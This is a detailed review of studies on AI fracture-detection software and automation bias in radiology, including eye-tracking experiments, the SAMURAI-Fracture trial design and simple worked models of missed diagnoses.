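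This comparison shows what happened when the software was available, which may be quite different from what happens when clinicians use it. The annotated image was on the last page of the patient's X-ray file, and the hospital could not tell who had opened it. Of 56 staff who answered a survey, 38 read X-rays every day but only 17 used the software every day.

Twenty-one respondents gave delay as a reason for not using the software, and 14 said they did not trust its results. The result took eight minutes on average to appear, and sometimes as long as 23. If the clinician already had the X-ray open, the result did not appear until they closed and reopened the file. In a fast-moving department, the clinician might have decided on the treatment, or asked a senior colleague, before the result was ready.

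Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues (2026), in *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, examined optional use of BoneView software by radiologists reporting emergency X-rays in Budapest. The radiologists identified 89.1% of fractures in November 2023, without the software, and 89.9% in February 2024, when they could consult it (p = 0.615).

BoneView alone detected 93.5% of the February fractures. The reports missed 57 of the 567 fractures that month, and the published counts imply that the software detected all 57. It is unclear whether the radiologists disagreed with these results or never looked at them. A post-report check would have raised a query for each one.

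The two months may not be comparable. BoneView detected only 87.8% of the November fractures, which suggests that the February fractures were easier to detect. If so, the radiologists would probably have done better in February even without BoneView.

The February figures are also odd. A single musculoskeletal radiologist decided which diagnoses were correct, and the counts imply that this radiologist never found the software and the report to be wrong about the same case. In November, there were eight such cases. If the errors were independent, February should have had about five. The reference radiologist may have been reluctant to overrule a diagnosis on which the software and the report agreed. That reluctance would hide any fracture that a radiologist missed by relying on the software.

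### The SAMURAI-Fracture trial

SAMURAI-Fracture is much larger than the Leipzig study and better controlled than the one in Milan. Novak and colleagues plan to include 45,000 patients from emergency departments and minor injury units run by four NHS trusts. The trusts form three groups, which are randomly assigned to begin with RBfracture on or off, with at least one group starting each way. The software then alternates monthly for six months. Each hospital is therefore compared with itself, and changes in the weather or in staffing are less likely to distort the result than in Milan.

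The trial's main outcome is the proportion of patients who have an unnecessary contact with the NHS because of a wrong diagnosis. This might be a telephone call or a second visit to the emergency department after a missed fracture, or an appointment at a fracture clinic after a false alarm. The ISRCTN entry defines the outcome more broadly to include extra imaging, unnecessary plaster casts and sick leave.

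This outcome is useful to the NHS, but it could improve without any fall in missed injuries. In Hardy and colleagues' randomised trial of immediate reporting, emergency clinicians made about three false alarms for every injury they missed. If the same is true in the Thames Valley, most of the unnecessary contacts will come from false alarms. A patient whose fracture nobody discovers has no unnecessary contact and would count as a success. Such cases may be more common in the months when the software is on, because the report writers also see the boxes it draws. The Thames Valley trial also separately counts recalls for missed fractures and unplanned return visits, which will be better measures of missed injuries.

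Novak and colleagues assume that the software will reduce unnecessary contacts from 5.5% to 4.0%. By the formula above, detecting this would take about 6,300 patients if each were randomised separately. The trial needs more, and its target is about seven times as high, because it switches the software on and off for whole hospitals, and patients treated in the same place and month tend to have similar outcomes. But it has only 18 monthly blocks to compare (three groups for six months), and extra patients within a block cannot fully make up for having so few blocks.

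The starting rate of 5.5% may be too high, because it equals the emergency clinicians' error rate in the trial by Hardy and colleagues, and not every error leads to an unnecessary contact.

Another difficulty is that using the software may change how clinicians read images without it. Someone who used it in March may spot more fractures unaided in April, or may have become less careful. Novak and colleagues intend to adjust for this with a statistical term for carry-over between months. However, after the first month, every month with the software off follows a month with it on. The only "off" months free of carry-over are the first months of the groups that started with the software off. There can be at most two of those, so the adjustment will depend on very little data.

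Radiobotics makes RBfracture and funds the trial, so it has an interest in a good result. It also appears among the protocol authors' affiliations. The trial has some protections against bias. Oxford University Hospitals sponsors it, the researchers registered its outcomes in advance, and the statistician who analyses the data will not know in which months the software was on. Novak and colleagues promise to publish the full analysis plan before the results.

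Recruitment began in January 2026, and ISRCTN gives the end of December as the completion date. The trial has not yet reported any results.

### Busy hours and quiet hours

*AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* describes the benefit of AI assistance as inconsistent across clinical contexts. Differences in the number of patients waiting could be one reason, but none of the studies here reports the software's effect separately for busy and quiet periods, or for interrupted and uninterrupted readings.

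The result of such a comparison is hard to predict. If clinicians miss more injuries when they are busy, there are more errors for the software to catch. But busy clinicians are also less likely to wait eight minutes for a result, and may have less time to check whether a box is right. The Leipzig reader study does not answer this question, because the residents had as long as they wanted for each X-ray.

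The closest evidence is about tiredness. Albano and colleagues cite a study from an orthopaedic hospital in Riga in which accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.2% with software, and they take this as a sign that such tools help experienced doctors who are physically tired. But software that helps a tired doctor on a quiet night may not help a rested one with 12 people waiting.

The field studies in Milan and Leipzig took place entirely at night or outside normal hours, so they cannot show whether the software helps more at those times than during the day. The researchers could still compare busier nights with quieter ones, but with 50 revised diagnoses in Leipzig and 58 recalls in Milan, they would probably detect only a very large difference.

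SAMURAI-Fracture may be large enough to compare results by patient volume. Its planned subgroups are department type, algorithm, fracture type and patient age, but the researchers could add patient volume with little extra work. They already intend to measure how long each patient stays, from registration to discharge. They could use the same records to count how many patients with suspected fractures were in the department when each X-ray was taken, as a rough measure of how busy it was.

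Detecting a difference in the software's effect between busy and quiet periods takes more patients than detecting an overall effect. Suppose half the patients come at busy times, and the software reduces unnecessary contacts by 1.5 percentage points more at those times than at others. Detecting this difference would take about 25,000 individually randomised patients, roughly four times as many as detecting an overall reduction of 1.5 points. The trial's monthly blocks should be less of a problem for this comparison, because each block contains both busy and quiet hours, so many of the differences between hospitals and months would cancel out.

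Even then, a larger benefit at busy times could be a larger benefit for junior staff, who might be on duty more often at those times. Recording the grade of the clinician who read each X-ray would help to separate the two effects. Interruptions are harder to study because hospital records do not usually include them. Researchers would have to watch a sample of shifts in both the "on" and "off" months and note which X-rays the clinician had to leave before reaching a decision.

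## Do readers look less carefully when software reads the same image?

Some readers look less carefully, but the recorded changes in their eye movements are mostly small, and studies disagree about the direction. The effect on missed findings is clearer. Readers who can see the software's output are more likely to miss abnormalities that the software misses, and more likely to find those it detects. Because good software detects most abnormalities, readers can still miss fewer overall.

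Nearly all of this evidence comes from mammograms (X-rays of the breast) and chest X-rays, and the readers were radiologists or breast screening specialists, not emergency clinicians.

### When the software misses a cancer

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten NHS breast screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without software, then the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial program from Lunit. The program scored suspicious regions from 0 to 100 and marked those scoring 10 or more. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the program had got wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and raised a false alarm on 14 of the 20 normal mammograms.

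On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without it and 39% with it. The same people read the same images in both conditions, so differences in reader skill or image difficulty cannot explain the fall.

Median specificity on the 14 normal mammograms that the software wrongly marked rose from 21% without the software to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these mammograms, which the software had marked in three places, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on this mammogram without the software, but only two did with it. Taib and colleagues counted any software mark on a normal mammogram as a false alarm, but a reader who was already worried may have found a score of 35 reassuring.

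The order of the rounds might also explain both results, because the unaided round always came first. If the readers had become more reluctant to call anything abnormal by the second round, sensitivity would have fallen and specificity would have risen, with or without software. A control group that read the mammograms twice without software would have tested this.

Other experiments make it less likely that the order of the rounds explains everything. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, used fake software so that they could choose its mistakes. They analysed the decisions of five radiologists on 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer. The researchers chose four of the cancers for the software to miss. Without software, the radiologists missed these four cancers in 2.7% of readings. When the software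 labelled them "Normal", the radiologists missed them in 20.7% to 33.0% of readings, depending on how the researchers presented the result. These percentages come from a statistical model and are imprecise, because five radiologists reading four cancers gave only 20 readings per condition.

The unaided session came first here too, but these radiologists did not become more reluctant to call X-rays abnormal. On eight normal X-rays that the fake software labelled "Abnormal", their false alarms rose from 51.4% to at least 80.5%. They followed the software both when it missed something and when it flagged a normal X-ray, whereas Taib and colleagues' readers apparently followed it only when it missed something. The display may explain the difference, since a score of 35 out of 100 conveys doubt that a plain "Abnormal" label does not.

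Bernstein and colleagues also describe an older experiment by Alberdi and colleagues on computer-aided detection, an earlier generation of software for mammograms. Among cancers the software had missed, readers working without it identified 46% and readers using it identified 21%. These were two separate groups of readers, so the order of the sessions could not have caused the gap, although a difference in skill between the groups might have contributed.

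The best-known experiment on this subject is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings. They saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the exact results:

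| Radiologists | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps are much larger than the fall that Taib and colleagues found, but they compare readings with right and wrong suggestions, not readings with and without software. They therefore combine the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice. A wrong BI-RADS category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer. The difference between the groups is still relevant to emergency imaging, because the least experienced radiologists relied most on the suggestions, and inexperienced readers are often the first to see emergency images.

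Smaller errors in the advice seem to have less influence. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with advice from software. The researchers had shifted 30% of the software's recommendations by one category. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports that the radiologists followed the altered advice in about a third of cases.

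### Where readers look

The extra misses could be search errors, or they could be decision errors, in which a reader looks at a cancer but dismisses it because the software has not marked it. Eye-tracking studies have not yet separated the two very well.

Taib and colleagues recorded fixations, the pauses during which the eye takes in detail. On the cancers that the software missed, readers made 0.47 fixations per second without software and 0.44 with it, a difference of about one fixation in a 30-second reading. In comments quoted by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Taib argues that readers put less effort into the search and so missed the cancers. This is possible, because the lost fixation might have been the one that landed on the cancer, but a 6% fall in the fixation rate is a weak explanation for why sensitivity nearly halved. The rate also does not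 show where readers looked.

The fixations also shortened slightly, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. AuntMinnie reports this change for the missed cancers, while Taib and colleagues' abstract reports it for the false alarms.

Taib and colleagues add that readers searched differently only when the software was wrong. This is puzzling, because a reader who sees no mark cannot know whether the software has missed a cancer or correctly found nothing. If unmarked images make readers relax, they should relax on normal images too. The test set had only six normal mammograms without marks, so the study could easily have missed such an effect. Readers spent longer on images with more marks, with a median of 34 seconds for four or more marks and 25 seconds for none. Some of that time would have gone on checking the marks, and heavily marked images may also be more complicated.

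Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, found a clearer change in search. Twelve breast radiologists read 150 mammography examinations, half of them showing cancer, with and without a program called Transpara:

| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% |
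| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The area under the curve is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal case. The increases in this measure and in time spent on cancers were statistically significant, as was the drop in coverage. The differences in sensitivity (p = 0.06), specificity and reading time could be due to chance.

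Gommers and colleagues describe the new pattern as a more efficient search. It probably was for most of these patients, because looking at healthy tissue finds nothing. However, readers may miss cancers that the software does not mark, because they now pay less attention to the parts of the breast where those cancers are. Average accuracy is a poor measure of this risk, because the software detects most cancers in such a set.

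In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers acknowledges that relying on wrong suggestions could lead to missed cancers, but the press release describes the risk as relatively low because software now performs about as well as radiologists. That reasoning considers only how often the software is wrong. Taib and colleagues measured how readers behave when it is wrong.

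The way radiologists used Transpara may also have helped them keep to their usual search. They saw an overall risk category first, and the marks appeared only when they clicked a button. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, quotes Gommers and colleagues' suggestion that radiologists began by searching as usual and concentrated on the marked regions only after clicking. This would explain why they looked at the cancers no sooner with the software. A fracture program that draws its boxes as soon as the X-ray opens might change the search more.

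In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) showed three radiologists 180 chest X-rays, first with boxes around suspected lung lesions and then, at least two weeks later, without them. When a box correctly marked a lesion, the radiologists looked at it 1.3 seconds sooner, spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image and covered about ten percentage points more of the lungs. Some of the extra time may be due to the order of the sessions, because the radiologists had not seen the images before the session with boxes.

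Matsumoto and colleagues analysed eye movements only for lesions with correct boxes, so their coverage result does not show what readers do when a box is missing. Their accuracy figures are more revealing. The researchers had left 24 of the 120 lesions unmarked, and in half of those images had put a box in the wrong place. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Marked lesions found, without and with boxes (of 96) | Unmarked lesions found, without and with boxes (of 24) |
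|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 67, then 80 | 14, then 17 |
| Radiologist 2 | 79, then 95 | 16, then 2 |
| Radiologist 3 | 61, then 82 | 11, then 13 |

Radiologist 2 found nearly every marked lesion but almost none of the unmarked ones. Their overall sensitivity rose only from 79% to 81%, so anyone who checked only the total would conclude that the boxes had no effect. The other two radiologists found more of both kinds. Three readers are too few to show how common Radiologist 2's behaviour is, but an average across readers can hide it.

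Software may affect trainees more than experts. Belde, Kapaj and colleagues, in *The Impact of AI on Eye Gaze Patterns in Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, tracked the gaze of six trainee radiologists and six chest specialists before, during and after they used software. They divided each chest X-ray into 49 squares, recorded the order in which each reader looked at them, and compared these sequences by counting the changes needed to turn one into another. The specialists' viewing order stayed consistent throughout. The trainees' viewing order became less consistent when the software was on and stayed that way after it was removed.

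An inconsistent search can still be careful. A trainee who goes straight to a box and then looks around the rest of the lungs may cover everything, though not in the usual order. The lasting change is more concerning, because a trainee who has lost a reliable routine may also do worse when the software is unavailable.

### Radiologists who gave the software too little weight

The largest of these experiments seems to point the other way. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised November 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of various abnormalities, sometimes with the software's probabilities on the screen and sometimes without. Agarwal and colleagues judged the answers against the average opinion of five chest specialists.

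The software was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, who would have done better by copying it. When radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved 18.3% closer to the software's on average, but they became no more accurate overall. They also took about 4% longer. The software improved accuracy when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, and reduced it when its prediction was in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, but harmed those who were already correctly confident that nothing was there, and this happened often enough to lower the average.

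Agarwal and colleagues describe how the radiologists combined the two opinions with this equation:

log(odds after) = b × log(L) + d × log(odds before)

"Odds before" are the odds the radiologist would give from the image alone. L is how many times more often the software produces its result when the abnormality is present than when it is absent. The weight b is how much the radiologist relies on the software, and d is how much they rely on their own judgement. Automation bias here means that b is larger than d. For the radiologists, b was smaller than d, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect.

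The radiologists also mistakenly treated the program's result as independent of their own reading. The two partly repeat each other because they are based on much of the same evidence from the same X-ray.

A reader can give the software too little weight and still make a mistake by following it. In an invented example, a clinician sees a faint line on a wrist X-ray and thinks there is a 60% chance that it is a fracture. The software, which has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, finds nothing.

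| How the clinician combines the opinions | Chance of a fracture |
|---|---|
| Ignores the software | 60% |
| Gives the software full weight, as an independent opinion | 14% |
| Gives the software half weight, as an independent opinion | 33% |
| Allows for the software missing 80% of fractures this faint | 56% |

The last row is the right answer because "no finding" means little when the software usually misses that kind of fracture. Even a sceptical clinician, who gives the software half the weight that the equation does, lowers their estimate of the chance of a fracture from 60% to 33% and probably sends the patient home without a cast.

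Agarwal and colleagues' result is compatible with Taib and colleagues', because radiologists may undervalue software across a list of cases and still defer to it too much on the cases where it fails. The two experiments also measured different things. Agarwal and colleagues inferred how much weight radiologists gave a stated probability and did not track their eyes. A reader could distrust a box and still stop searching sooner on an image without one.

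Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the same data using a wider set of 15 findings. Average accuracy was 90.09% without the software and 90.61% with it. Less accurate radiologists gained more, and so did those whose confidence matched their accuracy. Emergency clinicians may be less accurate than radiologists, which would increase their gain. But they often never learn which fractures they have missed, so their confidence may not match their accuracy, which would reduce the gain.

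Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to combine the software's opinion with their own properly, either the radiologist or the software should read most cases alone. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* reports that four commercial products failed to improve accuracy and increased false positives. These findings may not apply to fractures, where several of the reader studies in emergency imaging did find a gain.

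### Adding up the misses

To see whether software reduces missed fractures overall, we can divide the fractures into those it detects and those it overlooks. Let s be the software's sensitivity. Clinicians working alone find a share h₁ of the fractures the software detects and a share h₀ of those it overlooks. With the software, they find shares a₁ and a₀ respectively.

Sensitivity without the software is then s × h₁ + (1 − s) × h₀, and with it s × a₁ + (1 − s) × a₀. Subtracting the first from the second gives

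change in sensitivity = s(a₁ − h₁) − (1 − s)(h₀ − a₀)

The first term is the gain on fractures that the software detects. The second is the loss on fractures that it overlooks.

Suppose that 1,000 patients have fractures and that s = 0.90, h₁ = 0.87, h₀ = 0.67, a₁ = 0.97 and a₀ = 0.40:

| | Software detects the fracture | Software overlooks it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractures | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
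| Missed by clinicians alone | 117 | 33 | 150 |
| Missed by clinicians with software | 27 | 60 | 87 |

With the software, clinicians miss 63 fewer fractures, and their sensitivity rises from 85.0% to 91.3%. But they miss nearly twice as many of the 100 fractures that the software fails to detect, and the share of all misses that come from this group rises from 22% to 69%.

The numbers are invented but plausible. The sensitivity of 0.90 is close to the result from Kettering and to the 88% to 91% that *A Prospective Approach to Integration of AI Fracture Detection Software in Radiographs* gives for such programs working alone. The fall from 0.67 to 0.40 is slightly smaller than the one Taib and colleagues found for mammograms.

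People also seem to struggle with many of the fractures that software overlooks, which would make h₀ lower than h₁. *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application* compared software with radiologists on CT scans of the neck. Two radiologists disagreed on 25 scans, about 8% of the total, and 14 of these showed a fracture. The software missed seven of the 14, and those seven were almost half of all the fractures it missed.

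The overlap is far from complete, though. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, the software mostly missed subtle fractures, while the human readers overlooked some near the base of the neck of the thigh bone. Software also misses things that nearly every radiologist would see. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists examination?* covers 148 X-rays that more than 90% of radiologists read correctly. The software got 14 wrong and called four abnormal ones normal, including one that showed Paget's disease, a bone disorder it was not trained to detect. For such images h₀ is close to 1, so readers can lose the most accuracy by deferring to the software.

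In the example, the software would do harm overall only if it were much worse, with a sensitivity below 73% and the other values unchanged. Even if clinicians using the software missed every fracture it overlooks, they would still miss fewer in total, 127 instead of 150. The result depends more on how much the software helps with the fractures it detects. If it raised clinicians' detection of those by less than three percentage points, the losses would outweigh the gains.

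Readers' overall sensitivity can rise even if they miss more of the fractures that the software also misses. In the Leipzig reader study by Ziegner and colleagues, software with a sensitivity of 92% raised the residents' sensitivity from 84% to 87%. That could mean a gain of about three points on the fractures the software detected and no loss on those it missed. It could equally mean a gain of six points on the first group and a loss of 32 points on the second. The residents had committed to a diagnosis before seeing the software's result, which probably kept any loss small, but the overall sensitivity is not enough to confirm this.

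### False alarms, severity and workload

The formula counts only patients who have a fracture. If 30% of X-rays show one, there are about 2,333 normal X-rays alongside the 1,000 with fractures. A fall in specificity of 2.7 percentage points would then add about 63 false alarms, one for each missed diagnosis that the software prevents. Most people would accept that exchange if a false alarm meant a few days in a splint, but the extra false alarms would use up appointments at the fracture clinic.

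It also treats all fractures as equally serious. In the example, clinicians miss 90 fewer of the fractures the software detects and 27 more of those it overlooks. If a missed fracture in the second group did more than about three times as much harm as one in the first, patients would be worse off on balance. Most of the subtle fractures software overlooks seem unlikely to be that much more harmful, though hip and scaphoid fractures are exceptions.

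Findings the software isn't designed to detect, such as a collapsed lung, are a bigger concern. The software's sensitivity for them is zero, so the first term of the formula is also zero, and any effect of "no finding" on the reader makes detection worse. Researchers who study fracture software usually count only fractures, so their results would not include this loss.

A heavy workload could change all four human values. Hurried clinicians would probably find fewer fractures on their own, which lowers h₁ and h₀ and leaves more for the software to catch. If they did not wait for its result, a₁ would fall back towards h₁. If they accepted "no finding" more readily, a₀ would fall. Suppose that on a busy shift h₁ is 0.80, h₀ is 0.55, a₁ is 0.95 and a₀ is 0.25. The software then reduces misses from 225 to 120, a larger reduction than before, but misses among the fractures it does not detect rise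 from 45 to 75. The software could therefore be most useful on the shifts when clinicians rely on it most, although these values are guesses and time pressure might change them differently.

### From breast screening to emergency images

Prevalence is the most obvious difference between the two settings. About 0.4% of women screened in North America have cancer, according to an editorial by Wolfe that Hall (2025) quotes, whereas 27% of the X-rays in Kettering showed a fracture. But the experiments used far more cancers than real screening would include. Half of Gommers and colleagues' cases and two-thirds of Taib and colleagues' cases had cancer. A list with extra cancers may shift how readily readers call an image abnormal (*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*). The higher prevalence makes the experiments less like real screening and, if anything, more like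 a list of emergency X-rays, though they remain a poor guide to rare emergency findings.

Software errors were also far more common in Taib and colleagues' test than they should be in an emergency department. The program missed 35% of the cancers in the test set, whereas fracture software misses around 10% of fractures. These frequent errors might have made the readers wary, but only if they found the missed cancers themselves. In practice, a long run of correct results could make clinicians more trusting. In an editorial on the study, Clauser similarly argues that radiologists who are used to a program performing well may not notice when an update changes it. Most of Taib and colleagues' readers had little experience of using such software, so the study cannot show what happens after years of use.

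A cancer can be anywhere in a mammogram, and the woman usually has no symptoms to direct the search. An emergency clinician looking at a wrist X-ray, by contrast, has a small area to search and may already know from examining the patient where it hurts. Looking at less of the image would therefore matter less for a wrist X-ray than for a mammogram, though this reasoning doesn't extend to a whole-body CT scan.

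If the patient winces when the clinician presses on the scaphoid, the clinician also has a good reason to disregard the software's "no finding", and a₀ may be higher than it was for mammograms. Agarwal and colleagues' results only partly support this. The patient's written history made radiologists about 4% more accurate by the study's measure, but did not significantly change the software's effect. No one in that experiment met a patient, though, and examining the wrist may be more persuasive than reading a few lines of notes.

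Emergency readers are also less specialised than the screeners in Taib and colleagues' study, which could lower a₀. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, the least experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions most often, and in Belde and colleagues' study, the readers whose search changed were trainees. An emergency nurse practitioner or a doctor in the second month of a placement may resemble those readers more than a screener with 14 years' experience.

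Testing this directly would require enough fractures that the software overlooks. Kettering had 54 of them in 2,054 examinations. At that rate, the Leipzig trial's 262 examinations with the software on would have included about seven, too few to show whether the residents had relied on it. Researchers would have to deliberately collect such fractures, mix them with ordinary X-rays and ask emergency clinicians to read them with and without the software, in random order.

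## Does reliance on the software grow when readers are busy or interrupted?

Readers probably rely on software somewhat more when they are short of time, though the evidence is thin and none of it comes from emergency imaging. In an experiment on prescribing, interruptions made no difference to how often medical students missed errors that the software had also missed. But the students were interrupted only after they had started checking, so the experiment could not show whether interruptions stop people from checking at all.

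### Why a heavier load might matter

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed studies of complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than one should. It found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the tasks they do by hand compete with the automated one for their attention. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) quotes Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that people tend to favour the manual tasks. This makes sense, because nobody else will do those tasks and the automated one seems to need no help. People who trust the system more also expect to gain less from checking it.

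An emergency clinician's manual tasks include examining the next patient, answering the telephone and writing prescriptions. Clinicians usually have to search the X-ray themselves to discover that fracture software has missed a fracture. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right, clinicians will cut this search short on a busy shift.

Cutting it short may be rational if the software is very reliable, as Merritt and colleagues point out. The stopping rule for a wrist X-ray shows how this could work. Keep the numbers from that example, with a fracture in one X-ray in ten and a value of ten hours of patients' waiting time for finding it, and add software with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. When it reports "no finding", the chance of a fracture falls from 10% to about 1.2%, so the clinician should stop sooner:

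| | 4 patients waiting | 12 patients waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Search without software | 44 seconds | 34 seconds |
| Search after "no finding" | 23 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Share missed of the fractures software overlooks, without software | 1% | 3% |
| Share missed of the same fractures, with software | 9% | 28% |

When the software reports "no finding", the clinician searches for a little over 20 seconds less on both the busy and the quiet shift. Because the search was already short on the busy shift, the same cut raises the share of these fractures that the clinician misses by 25 percentage points, compared with 8 on the quiet shift. Reliance can therefore become more harmful on a busy shift even if clinicians trust the software no more than usual.

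If the clinician in this example accepts the software's correct results, they still miss about the same share of *all* fractures as before, because the software finds most of those that the shorter search would miss. The only benefit is the time saved for waiting patients. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the fractures the software overlooks are no harder for a person to see than others. Many of them are subtle, so a real clinician could miss more fractures than the example suggests.

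### The flight simulator experiment

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of complacency. In two experiments, 40 people used a PC flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed.

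For some people, the system's reliability (the share of malfunctions it detected) stayed at either a low or a high level. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than the others. When monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied.

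Merritt and colleagues describe complacency in this experiment as greatest when reliability was both high and constant. In their summary, Parasuraman and colleagues contrast constant reliability, whether low or high, with changing reliability. On that reading, people relaxed because the system was predictable, even if it was not very good. Fracture software stays the same between updates, so it might encourage complacency in the same way, but clinicians would notice its consistency only if they learned when it was wrong.

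People in the flight simulator had to watch the instruments while doing other tasks, so they could miss a failure by looking elsewhere at the wrong moment. A fracture, by contrast, stays on the screen until the clinician closes the image, and the clinician can finish reading before turning to another task. Other tasks would therefore make a clinician miss more fractures mainly by shortening the search, or by making the clinician think about something else during it.

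Merritt and colleagues cite eye-tracking studies in which people who missed an automated system's errors had looked less at the part of the screen that showed what the system was doing. But when researchers moved that display to the centre of the screen, complacency did not disappear, so having the information in view was evidently not enough if people were attending to their other tasks.

Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) apply these ideas to medicine in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*. They write that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it is usually reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. This is plausible, but the article has no data of its own to support it. Automation bias also does not require a heavy workload, since the breast screening readers in Taib and colleagues' study showed it when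 judging mammograms was their only task.

### Prescribing with good and bad alerts

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested interruptions and automated advice together. They recruited 120 students in the last two years of Australian medical degrees and gave each nine scenarios based on the work of junior doctors. Every scenario had a short patient history and a list of drugs to prescribe, including one that the patient should never be given. A pharmacist rated one of the nine possible prescribing errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

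In some scenarios, the prescribing system gave students no alerts. In others, it correctly warned them about the dangerous drug. In the rest, it failed to warn them about the dangerous drug and falsely warned them about a safe one. Students could look up any drug in a standard reference. The researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check.

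The scenarios also differed in difficulty. Simple ones had three drugs and six pieces of information, and complex ones had eight drugs and 17 pieces of information. In some of the simple scenarios, the system interrupted the student with a separate task, which was to find and remember three pieces of information and use them to calculate a dose. Each student completed one scenario for every combination of alert and difficulty, in random order:

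| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missed the dangerous drug** | | | |
| Simple scenario | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
| Simple, with interruption | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% |
| Complex scenario | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% |
| **Left out the safe drug** | | | |
| Simple scenario | 3.3% | 4.2% | 69.2% |
| Simple, with interruption | 6.0% | 1.0% | 59.5% |
| Complex scenario | 12.5% | 10.0% | 64.2% |

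Correct alerts prevented most of the missed errors, and incorrect alerts led students to miss many others. The increases from incorrect alerts are written in the abstract as 33.3%, 24.5% and 26.7%, but these are percentage points. In the simple scenarios, the share of students who missed the error rose from 45.8% to 79.2%, a relative increase of 73%.

Students did not always follow the alerts. About 8% missed the dangerous drug even though the system had correctly warned them, often because the patient was already taking it or needed treatment for the condition it treats. The students also had little experience, since only seven of the 120 had any previous training in electronic prescribing.

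An incorrect alert may be more misleading than no alert. A student who saw a warning about one drug might have thought they had found the problem and stopped looking, much as a reader who has found one fracture may miss another. The closest equivalent in imaging is software that misses a fracture and draws a box somewhere else. The 79% figure is therefore a poor guide to what happens when software reports "no finding".

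### The students who were never interrupted

With incorrect alerts, 79.2% of students missed the error in the uninterrupted scenario and 79.3% in the interrupted one. A modest effect is still possible, because the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way if we treat the two results as coming from separate groups. Interrupted students were slightly less likely to act on the false warning (59.5% compared with 69.2%), but this could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

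These results are harder to interpret because students were interrupted only when they opened the drug reference. Some never opened it, so Lyell and colleagues excluded them from this part of the analysis. This removed 36 students from the scenario with no alerts, 22 from the one with correct alerts and four from the one with incorrect alerts.

The four exclusions hardly affect the result for incorrect alerts. The share of all 120 students who missed the error would be 76.7% if all four had caught it and 80.0% if all four had missed it. The 36 exclusions in the scenario with no alerts matter much more. Of the 84 students who remained, 54.8% missed the error, but the rate among all 120 could have been anywhere from 38% to 68%.

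The experiment doesn't show whether interruptions made students rely on the alerts more or less. In the published figures, incorrect alerts added 33.3 percentage points to missed errors without interruptions and 24.5 points with them, which might suggest that interruptions reduced reliance. But if we count all 120 students, the second figure could be anything from about 8 to 42 points, so it could be lower or higher than the first.

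The exclusions could also hide harm from interruptions when there were no alerts. Students who never looked anything up presumably missed more errors than those who did. Such students are counted in the uninterrupted rate of 45.8% but excluded from the interrupted rate of 54.8%. Comparing only students who looked something up in both scenarios might have shown a gap of more than nine points.

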